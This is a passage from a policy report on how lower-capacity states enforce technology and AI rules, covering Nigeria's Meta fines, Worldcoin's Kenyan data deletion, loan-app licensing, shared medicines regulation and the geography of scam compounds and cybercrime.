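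Governments can misuse the power to suspend a foreign service. Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, days after the company removed a post by the president. The suspension lasted seven months, and a West African regional court later ruled it unlawful.

The Grok blocks were easier to defend because they targeted the chatbot and not the whole of X, lasted between five and 22 days, and responded to images that hardly anyone argues should be legal. But some people could still reach Grok, and the blocks also stopped others from using it lawfully. The Lowy Institute warns that unilateral bans may also push harmful content to services with less supervision.

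A government could usually achieve the same purpose with a narrower order. X's concession showed that a company can switch off one feature in one country. A regulator could therefore demand that first and block the service only if the company refuses. It would also help if each block expired after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it.

### Nigeria's US$220 million fine

Fines restrict speech less than blocks do, but they are easier to delay. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp US$220 million in July 2024, after investigating them for 38 months with the country's data protection authority. The commission found, among other things, that Meta shared Nigerians' data without authorisation, treated them worse than users elsewhere, and used its dominant position to force its privacy policies on them.

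Meta appealed to a specialist tribunal. On 25 April 2025 the tribunal upheld the fine and nearly all of the findings, rejected Meta's claim that it had not received a fair hearing, and set aside one order because it had no legal basis, according to the FCCPC (2025). The tribunal also awarded the agency US$35,000 for the cost of the investigation, less than US$1,000 for each month of work.

This case shows that a lower-capacity state can complete a case against a large company. A Nigerian agency gathered the evidence, wrote a decision and defended it against Meta's lawyers. The case was a clear success up to the ruling, but enforcement doesn't end there.

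Meta had 60 days to pay the fine, and that deadline passed in June 2025. Two months later, neither side would say whether Meta had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). In September 2026, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement after losing its first appeal, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). Companies rarely negotiate over fines they have already paid, so the fine was almost certainly still unpaid nearly 17 months after the tribunal's ruling.

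### The US$32.8 million fine that Nigeria gave up

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission brought its own case. After a 17-month investigation, in February 2025 it ordered Meta to pay a "remedial fee" of US$32.8 million and change how it handled the data of more than 60 million people. Meta sued in March, claiming the commission had denied it a fair hearing. The judge refused to suspend the orders while he considered the case. On 3 October, the day he was due to rule, the two sides told him they had agreed to settle.

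They signed the settlement on 30 October 2025, and the court approved it four days later. The newspaper Premium Times obtained the agreement and published its terms in an April 2026 investigation. The investigation also appeared on allAfrica as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026).

| Subject | Original orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
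| Money | Pay US$32.8 million | No fine; Meta pays the commission's lawyers for the lawsuit |
| Advertising based on behaviour | Get express and specific consent immediately | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Impact assessment | Assess how Meta's algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Meet the existing legal requirements for assessments |
| Sending data abroad | Stop unless the commission approves | Have safeguards |
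| Data about people who do not use Meta's services | Stop collecting it from users | No specific term |
| Public education | Link to videos about the dangers of unlawful data processing, and run programmes with schools and charities | Neither of these measures |
| Liability | Findings that Meta broke the law | No admission by either side |

An inspector could have checked whether Meta was complying with most of the original orders, for example by seeing whether Nigerian users were asked for consent before Meta used their behaviour to choose adverts. In the settlement, Meta promises to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, and it would be very hard to prove that a company had not tried hard enough. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the law already required what Meta had promised.

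The commission's spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, defended the settlement as part of a strategy to correct breaches rather than rely only on fines. He said the commission wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses", and that Meta had run privacy awareness campaigns with it.

In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme, supported by Meta, that includes public campaigns and training for data protection officers. According to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026), the commission said Meta had committed to the programme as part of the settlement and that nothing in the deal limited the commission's statutory powers. Premium Times' account of the agreement mentions "specific remedial considerations" but no such programme. The agreement bars the commission from starting new proceedings over the same matters, but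 the commission can still act on future breaches.

The best argument for the settlement is that the commission might have lost in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in Lagos struck down a third Nigerian penalty, the advertising regulator's 60 billion naira (about US$37 million) sanction against Facebook's Nigerian company. The judge ruled that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026). Meta had also complained of an unfair hearing in the data protection case.

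Still, the commission seems to have given up too much. Even if it had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, the fine had an expected value of about US$3.3 million, roughly equal to the commission's compliance revenue for 2025. The money might have gone to the treasury, so the commission may have had little reason to hold out for it. It could also have dropped the fine and kept the specific orders, which would have helped Nigerian users more than the money.

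According to Techpoint Africa, the three penalties came to US$290 million. By September 2026, about US$70 million of that no longer stood, and Meta was negotiating over the rest. In terms of the expected penalty, Nigerian agencies have shown that they can detect breaches and impose large fines, but very little of the total has remained intact so far.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. In September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled that Meta could not rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for profiling them, and ordered it to pay US$100,000 and comply within eight weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The ruling sets a clearer rule about advertising than the commission's settlement does. The same month, another judge dismissed a US$25 million privacy claim because the applicant had too little evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court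 dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). A regulator with the power to demand records could have helped obtain more evidence.

### Worldcoin's deletion of Kenyan data

Kenya got a foreign company to comply without collecting a fine. In 2023, Worldcoin, a digital identity and cryptocurrency project, began scanning Kenyans' irises at shopping malls and other public places, giving each person tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly US$50). The data protection commissioner told it to stop, but it continued until the government suspended it that August, according to Techpoint Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data following court order*.

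The Katiba Institute then took Worldcoin to court. On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled that people's consent was invalid because Worldcoin had induced it with tokens, and that the company had not carried out a proper impact assessment. The judge gave Worldcoin seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision, according to allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*.

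The deletion took much longer than a week. Worldcoin had moved the data to Germany, and officials from the commissioner's office went there in November 2025 to supervise its destruction, according to Nation's *Worldcoin* (2025). The office publicly confirmed the deletion in January 2026, eight months after the order.

This order was easier to enforce than Nigeria's for several reasons. Deletion is a single, definite act that an official can watch. It also did little harm to Worldcoin's business, because the company's Kenyan operation had been closed since 2023, whereas Nigeria wanted Meta to change an advertising business that was still making money. Worldcoin also had reason to cooperate because it cannot restart in Kenya until it meets the legal requirements, and because regulators in Europe and Southeast Asia were examining or restricting it too.

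Officials can watch a company erase files, but they cannot easily prove that no copy exists elsewhere. The order also could not undo any use Worldcoin had made of the scans in the two years before it. Even so, a charity, a judge and a few travelling officials achieved more than most fines do. The case depended on Kenyan law, which let civil society groups sue in the public interest and let the court review a private company's conduct.

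### Brazil's order on AI training

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train its AI models, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Meta suspended some of its AI tools in Brazil. At the end of August the ANPD let the training resume under a plan that required Meta to notify users, give them a simpler way to object, and leave out children's data.

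The fine was too small to explain why Meta cooperated, since a full year of disobedience would have cost it about US$3.3 million. The order mattered more because it took away something Meta wanted, and because Brazil is a very large market that Meta would not want to lose. The ANPD also did not have to examine a model or prove harm. It could compare Meta's new privacy policy with the law and act early in the training.

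### Market power and the threat to leave

Brazil's success fits an argument that countries without AI developers can still have considerable power over AI. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, the academics Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish developer states, mainly the United States and China, from deployer states, where businesses adapt and use the models. A deployer state can punish a local business without foreign help. Hacker and colleagues expect these businesses to be numerous and fairly small, which would give them less power over the regulator than a large platform has. Businesses that obey the rules would also want the regulator to catch competitors that don't.

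This argument applies well to the lender in Manila. The Philippine authorities could order the lender to stop using an untested model, and the model's developer would then have to produce test results or lose a customer. But the argument depends on competition, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge. In a small country, one bank or mobile-money company may dominate the market, and the heaviest user of AI may be the government. The argument also doesn't cover services such as Grok and Facebook, which reach people without going through a local business.

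Hacker and colleagues think that only a handful of states can enforce their rules against developers abroad. They advise the others to form coalitions and influence international technical standards, since standards bodies usually give each country one vote. That may help in the long run, but it does not help people whose photos chatbots have already altered to show them naked.

A company can also threaten to leave. It has a financial reason to stay only if it expects to earn more in the country than it would spend on complying and paying penalties. Suppose a platform makes a profit of US$2 a year from each user, and following a new rule would cost it US$3 million a year. (Both figures are invented.) In a country with 60 million users, the rule would take 2.5 per cent of the platform's US$120 million profit. In a country with 500,000 users, it would cost three times the profit, and the platform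 would probably leave.

Meta threatened to leave Nigeria over its fines, and the FCCPC called the threat a calculated attempt to provoke a public reaction. Two months after the payment deadline, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were still running there. The US$220 million fine was about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, so the company could easily afford it. But the fine may have been large compared with what Meta earns in Nigeria, and that comparison matters more to a decision about whether to stay.

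Such a threat can work even if the company does not intend to carry it out. More than 50 million Nigerians use WhatsApp, according to DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024), and many would blame the government if it disappeared. The commission may have settled with Meta on generous terms partly because it feared that blame, although it has not said so.

A small country is more likely to get a foreign company to comply when it asks for something the company already does elsewhere. Ndatse said that Meta's privacy notices and consent options in Nigeria come from a global system shaped by stricter rules, such as Europe's. Extending an existing feature to another country costs a company little, so even a market of 500,000 people might be worth keeping. A rule that requires a separate product for that market is much more likely to make the company leave.

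Wealth does not remove these limits. Singapore is rich and has highly skilled regulators, but its market is small. Jamin Tan, an official at its technology regulator, said that a small nation cannot take "a take it or leave it approach to global players", according to IAPP (2025), the website of a privacy professionals' association.

Italy has a large market but still failed to make Clearview AI comply. Clearview, an American company, collected images of people's faces from the internet and sold access to them to law enforcement. Italy's data protection authority fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. More than two years later, Clearview had neither paid nor deleted the data, according to Guido Scorza, a member of the authority. He said that the company never answered the authority's notices, and that no international agreement let Italy enforce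 the decision in the United States.

Clearview seems to have had little to lose in Italy. It did not need Italian users, because it could copy Italians' photographs from abroad. Even a rich state cannot threaten such a company with the loss of its market. Blocking access to Clearview in Italy would not have helped either, since the company could still have copied the photographs.

Even when a company operates in Europe, regulators can wait years to collect fines. By 2024 Ireland had collected only a small fraction of the data protection fines it had imposed over five years, partly because companies appealed. The Irish authority can at least expect to collect from companies with European headquarters in Dublin once their appeals run out. If Meta loses its last appeal in Nigeria and still does not pay, Nigeria's agencies have less to seize and might need help from businesses that Meta depends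 on, such as app stores and banks.

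## Using the capacity of other states, companies and funders

Regulators can draw enforcement power from several outside sources, including app stores and banks. They can also use another country's assessment of a product, share specialists with neighbouring countries, or persuade funders of AI projects to demand an independent examination. The state always has to do some of the work itself, and many of the failures so far have happened in that part.

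### Loan apps and the Play Store

During the 2010s, lenders in Africa and Asia began offering small loans through phone apps. Some apps copied the borrower's contact list, and when a payment was late, the lender sent threats or humiliating messages to relatives and employers. Regulators had trouble finding lenders with no local office. But most phones there run Google's Android, so nearly every lender wanted its app in Google's Play Store.

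Google began requiring proof of a licence from loan apps in Kenya and Nigeria in January 2023, after setting similar rules for Indonesia and the Philippines. A Kenyan lender has to appear in the central bank's public directory, and a Nigerian one needs an approval letter from the FCCPC, the agency that fined Meta. Later in 2023 Google barred personal loan apps everywhere from reading contacts and photos. This ban took away the harassers' main tool, and a small country could hardly have obtained it alone.

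The regulator still has to decide who deserves a licence. Kenya's central bank had licensed 10 of 288 applicants when its deadline passed in September 2022, and 126 of more than 700 by June 2025. If an app store accepts only licensed lenders, a slow regulator keeps honest applicants off the market, but if the store also accepts lenders with pending applications, dishonest lenders can apply and keep operating.

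Many loan apps have been removed, but many new ones have appeared. India's government told parliament that Google had removed more than 2,500 loan apps between April 2021 and July 2022, and another 2,200 between September 2022 and August 2023. The second figure would probably have been much lower if the first round had driven the lenders out. By late 2024 Indonesian authorities had blocked more than 9,000 illegal online lenders since 2017, in a market with about 100 licensed ones. Neither count shows how many were old lenders under new names.

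In 2023 the security company ESET found 18 deceptive loan apps that people had downloaded more than 12 million times from the Play Store. Google removed 17, and the other stayed after its developer changed how it worked. Lenders also offered such apps on websites, where Google's licence check does not apply. Removing an app therefore cuts off a lender's easiest route to customers but does not stop the lender.

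A licence is also weak evidence of how a lender treats people. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner still had to fine one app operator, Mulla Pride, nearly three million shillings (about US$20,000) for sending threatening messages to people whose details it had obtained from third parties.

An AI regulator could copy this method for products that reach people through a store, such as apps that undress people in photographs or chatbots that pose as doctors. It would not work for the scoring model in Manila, which runs on a server and is not distributed through an app store. Governments could also abuse the method, because they can ask a store to remove an opposition party's app as easily as a fraudster's. Publishing every request and its legal basis would help outsiders notice such abuse.

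### How medicines regulators share assessments

Reliance means a regulator gives significant weight to another regulator's assessment but still makes its own decision. Medicines agencies have done this for years, partly because few can afford specialists in every kind of drug.

Litsiou, Snow and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*, describe how their employer, AstraZeneca, tested the method. The company wanted approval for a new use of a lung cancer drug already on sale. It gave regulators the clinical data it had sent to the European Medicines Agency, along with the agency's full report and its questions and answers. Each regulator then chose whether to accept the European conclusion, check parts of it or ask for more.

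An outside rating makes it easier for a state to choose which regulators to rely on. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades medicines regulators on four maturity levels, and level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system, according to GMP Publishing's *WHO*. Ten African regulators had reached level 3 by October 2026, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026).

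Regulators can also produce an assessment together. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a joint scheme in 2013 and named it ZaZiBoNa after themselves. Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*, set out the procedure:

1. The company applies and pays in at least two member countries.
2. A coordinator assigns one country to review the product and another to check that review.
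3. The WHO checks the quality of the reports.
4. Assessors from the member countries discuss the product at a quarterly meeting and agree on a recommendation.
5. Each country makes its own decision.

By October 2019 the members had finished with 203 products. They recommended 56 per cent and advised against 20 per cent, and companies withdrew the rest.

The African Medicines Agency, an African Union body, is applying the same idea to the whole continent. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026) report in *The African Medicines Agency* on a pilot that ran before the agency opened. Assessors took on 24 products and dropped three for breaking the pilot's terms. They listed 12 of the remaining 21 as acceptable, rejected two and deferred seven.

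| Arrangement | Reported time | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ZaZiBoNa | Median of 9 months to a recommendation in 2019, after 18 months in 2018 | Each country's own decision |
| East African joint reviews | Median of 553 days in 2015 and 259 days in 2023 | Any change in how difficult the products were |
| African Medicines Agency pilot | 194 to 208 days to a listing | National approval, which took 2 to 28 working days in four countries and longer in some others |
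| AstraZeneca's trial | Average of 4.8 months, against a usual 7.8 | Four of the 13 participants, which took longer |

The time savings look real but smaller than the averages suggest. In AstraZeneca's trial, Kenya took 7.25 months instead of its usual 12, and Indonesia took 7.75 instead of 15. But Nigeria took seven months instead of three, because audits at its agency held up every application, and Ghana and the Philippines had still not decided 19 months after the company applied. Some regulators that received the European report without formally joining the trial were also very fast. Oman, for example, approved the drug in a week, so part of the saving might have happened without the trial.

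### What the relying state still has to do

National procedures caused many of the delays. In some ZaZiBoNa countries, officials sent the joint questions to the company late or not at all, so a product reached neighbouring markets at different times. Zimbabwe founded the scheme and coordinates it, but joint reviews accounted for only 4 to 11 per cent of its yearly registrations between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*.

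Law is another obstacle. The African Medicines Agency's opinions are not binding, and 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its treaty by late October 2026, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). Ratifying is not enough if national law still requires a full local review. Ismail and colleagues found that many authorities went back to full reviews after the pilot listed a product, because nobody had settled what should happen next. Darko runs the agency, so this admission is more persuasive than the article's praise for the pilot.

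A regulator that relies on another country's review also needs the complete report. In a survey of drug companies reported in *Reliance into Action*, 54 per cent named access to unredacted reports as a possible hurdle, and 41 per cent named the lack of a legal framework. The regulator must then have someone read the report, confirm that the product is the same one and watch for problems after approval. It cannot judge the quality of the foreign review without assessors of its own.

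### Why an AI assessment travels less well

A medicine tablet contains the same substance in Kampala as in Paris, and an inspector can test it to make sure. It is harder to confirm that an AI system is the same one that was assessed abroad, because the developer may have updated it since then or the local buyer may have connected it to different data. A regulator relying on the foreign assessment would need the exact version number and a promise that the developer will report changes.

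An unchanged system can perform differently in another population. Suppose a specialist clinic tests software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The software catches 90 per cent of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those without it. If 10 per cent of the clinic's patients have tuberculosis, two-thirds of the patients it flags have the disease. In a village where 1 per cent of people have tuberculosis, only about 15 per cent of those flagged would have it, even with the same error rates. Those rates may also get worse if the village's X-ray machine is older.

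Language causes a similar problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that systems sold for use in Spanish or Portuguese may have been trained mostly on English and Chinese text. A test in English would miss mistakes that appear only in a regional dialect.

The biggest problem may be that there is often no independent assessment to use. The EU's AI Act lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so a regulator in Nairobi that relied on the European process would often be relying on the developer's own assessment.

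Medical software is the most promising exception. Programs that read scans usually count as medical devices, and in July 2026 the WHO published a list of 12 device regulators whose reviews other countries can use (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). A health ministry could therefore use a foreign review of an AI product even if its country has no AI law. The list is transitional, however, and the regulator or buyer is responsible for using it (WHO, 2026).

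A local regulator could sensibly borrow findings that depend little on place, such as those on security flaws, faults in the training data or a model's ability to help with weapons, and then test error rates on its own population and in its own languages. For the tuberculosis software, that might mean comparing its readings of a few hundred local X-rays with laboratory results, which is far cheaper than repeating the whole assessment.

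### Regional bodies

Regional organisations have produced a lot of guidance on AI but very little that could help an agency with a case. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers all 55 members but is not binding. A 2025 declaration announced a US$60 billion fund, but the money is for infrastructure, talent and companies rather than enforcement.

African researchers are building some shared expertise. The University of Cape Town is setting up a hub on AI safety, peace and security with Canadian and British money, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The Center also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from five African countries, Indonesia and India. These groups can train officials and exchange information, but they cannot demand a company's records.

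In Southeast Asia, ASEAN has a voluntary guide to AI governance, and in October 2025 its leaders endorsed a regional AI safety network to share knowledge. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products). That would let a test in Malaysia count in Indonesia.

Latin American countries have cooperated more on building AI than on enforcing rules for it. Institutions in 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, an open language model project led by a Chilean research centre. The closest the region has come to joint enforcement is the coordinated action over ChatGPT that the Ibero-American network of data protection authorities began in May 2023. The network cannot issue fines, so any penalty would have to come from one of its members.

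Sharing a regulator could save states a lot of money. Planners estimated that the African Medicines Agency's core team of 43 would cost US$7.57 million in staff costs for eight months of 2025. If the 31 states that had ratified the agency's treaty by then shared the cost equally, each would pay about US$370,000 a year, less than half the estimated cost of a 15-person AI unit in Kenya. But the agency took 16 years to set up, and an AI body that took as long would miss many generations of models. African governments began harmonising medicines regulation in 2009, adopted the treaty in 2019 and had a working agency only in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026).

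### What Kenya gains from the safety institute network

Kenya helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, alongside Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, one more than at the launch.

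The clearest benefit for Kenya is testing in its own languages. In a joint exercise led by Singapore in 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The testers used human reviewers and an AI judge, and found that the models' safeguards varied between languages. Kenya supplied people who could judge the Kiswahili answers, and gained a method it can reuse on other models.

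Membership gives Kenya no new legal powers. The network cannot order a developer to fix a fault that appears in Kiswahili, and Kenya's regulators would still have to turn the method into tests of the products that Kenyan banks and ministries use.

### Making evaluation a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think audits are scarce because hardly anyone has to pay for them, rather than because states are weak. Auditors learn by auditing, so their skills grow where someone pays for the work. About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in development projects, an estimated US$350 million to US$600 million a year. As far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Requiring it in grant and loan agreements could create demand for audits without a new law or regulator.

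Under the proposal, evaluation would start at the design stage and continue while the system is in use. The project's budget would pay for it, and the parties would agree to publish the results before anyone knew what they were. Evaluators would focus on how the system affects people, not on the model.

The cost would be modest. One per cent of the estimated funding is US$3.5 million to US$6 million a year, enough for 70 to 120 audits at an assumed US$50,000 each. Fewer than 20 audits and assessments were published in the past decade. Governments could also find money in their own budgets. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, allocates less than half of 1 per cent of its roughly US$4.25 billion to oversight.

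This approach has some precedent. In 2005 medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 per cent before registration became mandatory to 8 per cent afterwards, though other changes in research may explain part of that fall. The journals had leverage because researchers badly wanted to publish, just as a development bank has leverage over a borrower while it still has an instalment to pay.

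Chowdhury and Das would object that weak institutions are the structural cause, and that money for audits cannot replace working databases and trained officials. The international institution that had funded the Latin American child-welfare model prompted the audit of it, which supports the funding argument. But the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. Publishing a finished report takes almost no money or skill, so they were apparently unwilling to do it, and a clause requiring publication would have helped.

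The structural view is stronger on what happens after an audit. One of the 13 systems that Eticas assessed with Germany's development agency warns of landslides in Rwanda. An evaluator can make the system's risk maps more accurate, but someone still has to carry the warning to a village and find shelter for the people who leave. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept this. They call state capacity "the binding constraint" in one part of their paper, although they argue elsewhere that the gap is fundamentally about funding. The two claims are consistent if funders can get systems examined but cannot make a weak ministry act on the findings.

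Eticas would profit from the proposed clause because it sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The clause would also cover only systems that these funders pay for. The lender in Manila bought its model with its own money, so no development bank can insist on an audit. For systems like that, the government would have to create demand for audits, for example by buying only from companies that publish independent evaluations. This would also reward careful developers, who now gain no certificate or advantage in public contracts by following an auditor's advice.

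### Google's money and Nigeria's strategy

Funders and companies can also use their money to influence the rules. Nigeria is the usual example, and the best-known figure is Google's US$2.1 million. *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes the money as a fund to support the implementation of Nigeria's AI strategy. Chowdhury and Das cite Just Security but write that Google committed the money to the strategy's development, which is misleading.

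The original announcement, Balogun's *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, supports Just Security's wording. It names five organisations that would receive the money from Google's charitable arm. They would teach AI skills and online safety, and one would help public institutions with cybersecurity. Google announced the grants on 28 November 2025 (Oluka, 2025), seven months after the strategy was launched in April and about two months after it was published in September (OECD, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*, 2026). The grants are therefore not evidence that Google paid for drafting the strategy.

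The evidence of a conflict of interest is better. According to Just Security, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop behind the strategy, and the strategy says it was guided by a report in which Google, which sells cloud services, recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies". Companies subject to the rules can usefully explain how their products work, but a government should get that advice in a public consultation where the companies' critics can respond.

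Company-funded training for regulators creates a subtler problem. The Global Center on AI Governance lists Google as its partner for a project that combined training for African data protection authorities with a white paper on cloud policy. Officials who may one day investigate Google have a reason to avoid putting the next course at risk, even though the Center may well have taught this one independently. Some of these authorities can afford little training of their own. A government could avoid the problem by paying for the training from a levy on all large technology companies and letting none of them choose the teachers or topics.

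Dependence can also make enforcement more damaging to the state. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a US$200 million partnership that includes grants and free use of Anthropic's models for health and education projects in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the ambition but warn that many services could come to depend on one commercial model. If a regulator later found a serious fault in that model, suspending it might also shut down clinics' advice lines that rely on it. Chinese companies create similar ties through infrastructure. Huawei has pledged more than US$400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, according to the Social Science Research Council.

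Cai and Guan recommend contract clauses that prevent countries from becoming locked in to one supplier. Such a clause could guarantee that a health ministry can export its data and test the service with a second model before the free period ends. The ministry should ask for this before it accepts the gift, because the supplier has much less reason to agree once the clinics depend on its model.

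## Where misuse and unsafe deployment concentrate

Criminals and careless companies that can choose their location have a reason to pick a state that cannot enforce its rules, so AI-assisted crime and untested AI systems might gather in lower-capacity states. It is hard to tell whether they do, because the usual statistics measure different things. If a scammer in Cambodia uses a server in the United States to rob a pensioner in Australia, a map of cybercrime could place the crime in any of the three countries. The map would not show a lender in Manila that uses an untested scoring model.

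It helps to ask separately where offenders work, where their victims live, and where organisations use AI systems without checks, because low state capacity explains a different amount in each case.

### Scam compounds in the Mekong region

Much of the concern about offenders centres on scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked and forced to take part, defraud people online. Lucente cites estimates that cyber-scam operations take about US$64 billion a year worldwide, including more than US$43.8 billion in the Mekong region of Southeast Asia. The region has about three-quarters of the known compounds. The UN agency UNODC had earlier put the annual profits of the region's scam centres at just under US$40 billion, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*.

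In July 2026 UNODC published a much larger figure for 2025, US$88.3 billion to US$114.1 billion. It covers losses across East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, as the Reuters journalist Poppy McPherson reported, so it includes victims in rich countries such as Japan and Australia. It describes where people lost money, not where the scammers were. SC Media's *Southeast Asia’s cyber-fraud industry expands globally, costing billions* (2026) presents the figure as a cost to "the region", which makes Southeast Asia look like both the source of the scams and the place where the losses occurred.

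Scam losses more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026). UNODC stated at the time that the 2023 estimate of US$18 billion to US$37 billion covered only East and Southeast Asia. The 2025 estimate also includes Australia and New Zealand, but they have only about 32 million people in a region of more than two billion, so their inclusion probably explains little of the rise. Even the lowest estimate for 2025 is 2.4 times the highest for 2023. A change in method could still explain some of the increase.

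Scammers use AI to write convincing messages, fake their faces and voices during live calls, and translate conversations so that they can target victims in many languages, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). Yet the industry also advertises for people who speak German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish or Norwegian, according to Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026). This recruitment suggests that software can't yet do the whole job, and that AI has probably made each worker more productive without replacing many of them so far. UNODC forecasts that criminals will adopt AI agents that find and manipulate victims with less human help.

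An AI law in the host country would make little difference to scam syndicates. A syndicate that already commits fraud and holds people captive will not register its chatbot or write an impact assessment. If weak enforcement attracts scammers, it is the weak enforcement of ordinary criminal law that matters.

### What happens after a raid

UNODC found that recent crackdowns had displaced scam operations without dismantling them. McPherson reports that gangs have moved from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to Timor-Leste, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. UNODC calls their search for places with weak governance and regulation "jurisdiction shopping". According to research that Lucente cites, some countries serve the industry without hosting scam compounds, for instance by laundering its money.

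In INTERPOL's 2025 survey, 72 per cent of the African countries that replied (about 26 of 36) reported scam centres. Of the countries that reported them, five said the centres were only "slightly" present, and nine said "very" or "extremely". The survey recorded what police perceived, and many of these centres may be local businesses with no connection to the Mekong region.

Operations also move within a country. Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, said that large centres "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped". Shin said the operations had moved into villas and other properties where Cambodian police would have more trouble finding them. Satellite internet lets scammers work in remote places, so a government cannot shut down a compound just by cutting its cable. Koroleva reports that smugglers hide satellite equipment among legitimate cargo in the seas between Indonesia, Malaysia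 and the Philippines.

According to SC Media's summary, enforcement has displaced the industry without shrinking it. The evidence for displacement is good, but nobody knows how large the industry would be if police had left it alone. Raids may have limited its growth, because moving is expensive, a villa holds fewer workers than a compound, and a gang has to find new officials to bribe. Raids can also free trafficked workers, which is worth doing even if the gang reopens elsewhere.

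Still, a syndicate needs only one country where it can operate. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten countries could host it, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it out, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Raising each country's chance to 95 per cent would increase that to only about 60 per cent. Better policing in Timor-Leste would therefore protect Timor-Leste, but it might do little for a pensioner in Australia unless other possible hosts improved too.

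### The World Cybercrime Index

Scam compounds account for only part of online crime. INTERPOL puts global losses to financial fraud in 2025 at US$442 billion, according to Lucente, nearly seven times the estimated revenue of cyber-scam operations. Researchers have struggled to determine where the other offenders are.

Technical records can be a poor guide to where cybercriminals live. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* mapped internet addresses associated with cybercrime and found the most in high-income regions and the fewest in lower-middle-income ones. But an address identifies a computer, and its owner may know nothing about the crime. An offender in Romania might use hijacked computers in the United States to send spam with links to fake websites in China. Rich regions have more computers to hijack or rent, so they will have more of these addresses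 wherever the criminals live. Court records are also misleading, because a country that prosecutes many cybercriminals looks worse than one that ignores them.

Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, asked people who track cybercriminals for a living. Between March and October 2021, 92 experts completed their survey. All were current or recent investigators or intelligence officers with at least five years' experience. The survey covered five kinds of profit-driven crime:

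- technical products and services, such as writing malicious software
- attacks and extortion, including ransomware
- theft of data and identities
- scams
- cashing out and money laundering

For each kind of crime, an expert could name up to five countries where significant offenders were based, then rate those offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for each kind is its average rating multiplied by the share of the 92 experts who named it, then by ten. A country named by 46 experts with an average rating of 8 would score 8 × 0.5 × 10, or 40 out of 100. The overall index combines the five kinds in a similar way.

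Russia ranked first for cybercrime, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania. None of these is among the world's weakest states, and the United States has some of the best-equipped cybercrime investigators. If low capacity were the main cause, a country like South Sudan would be more likely to rank first. It has few specialists to catch offenders, but probably also few people with the skills and connections to commit cybercrime.

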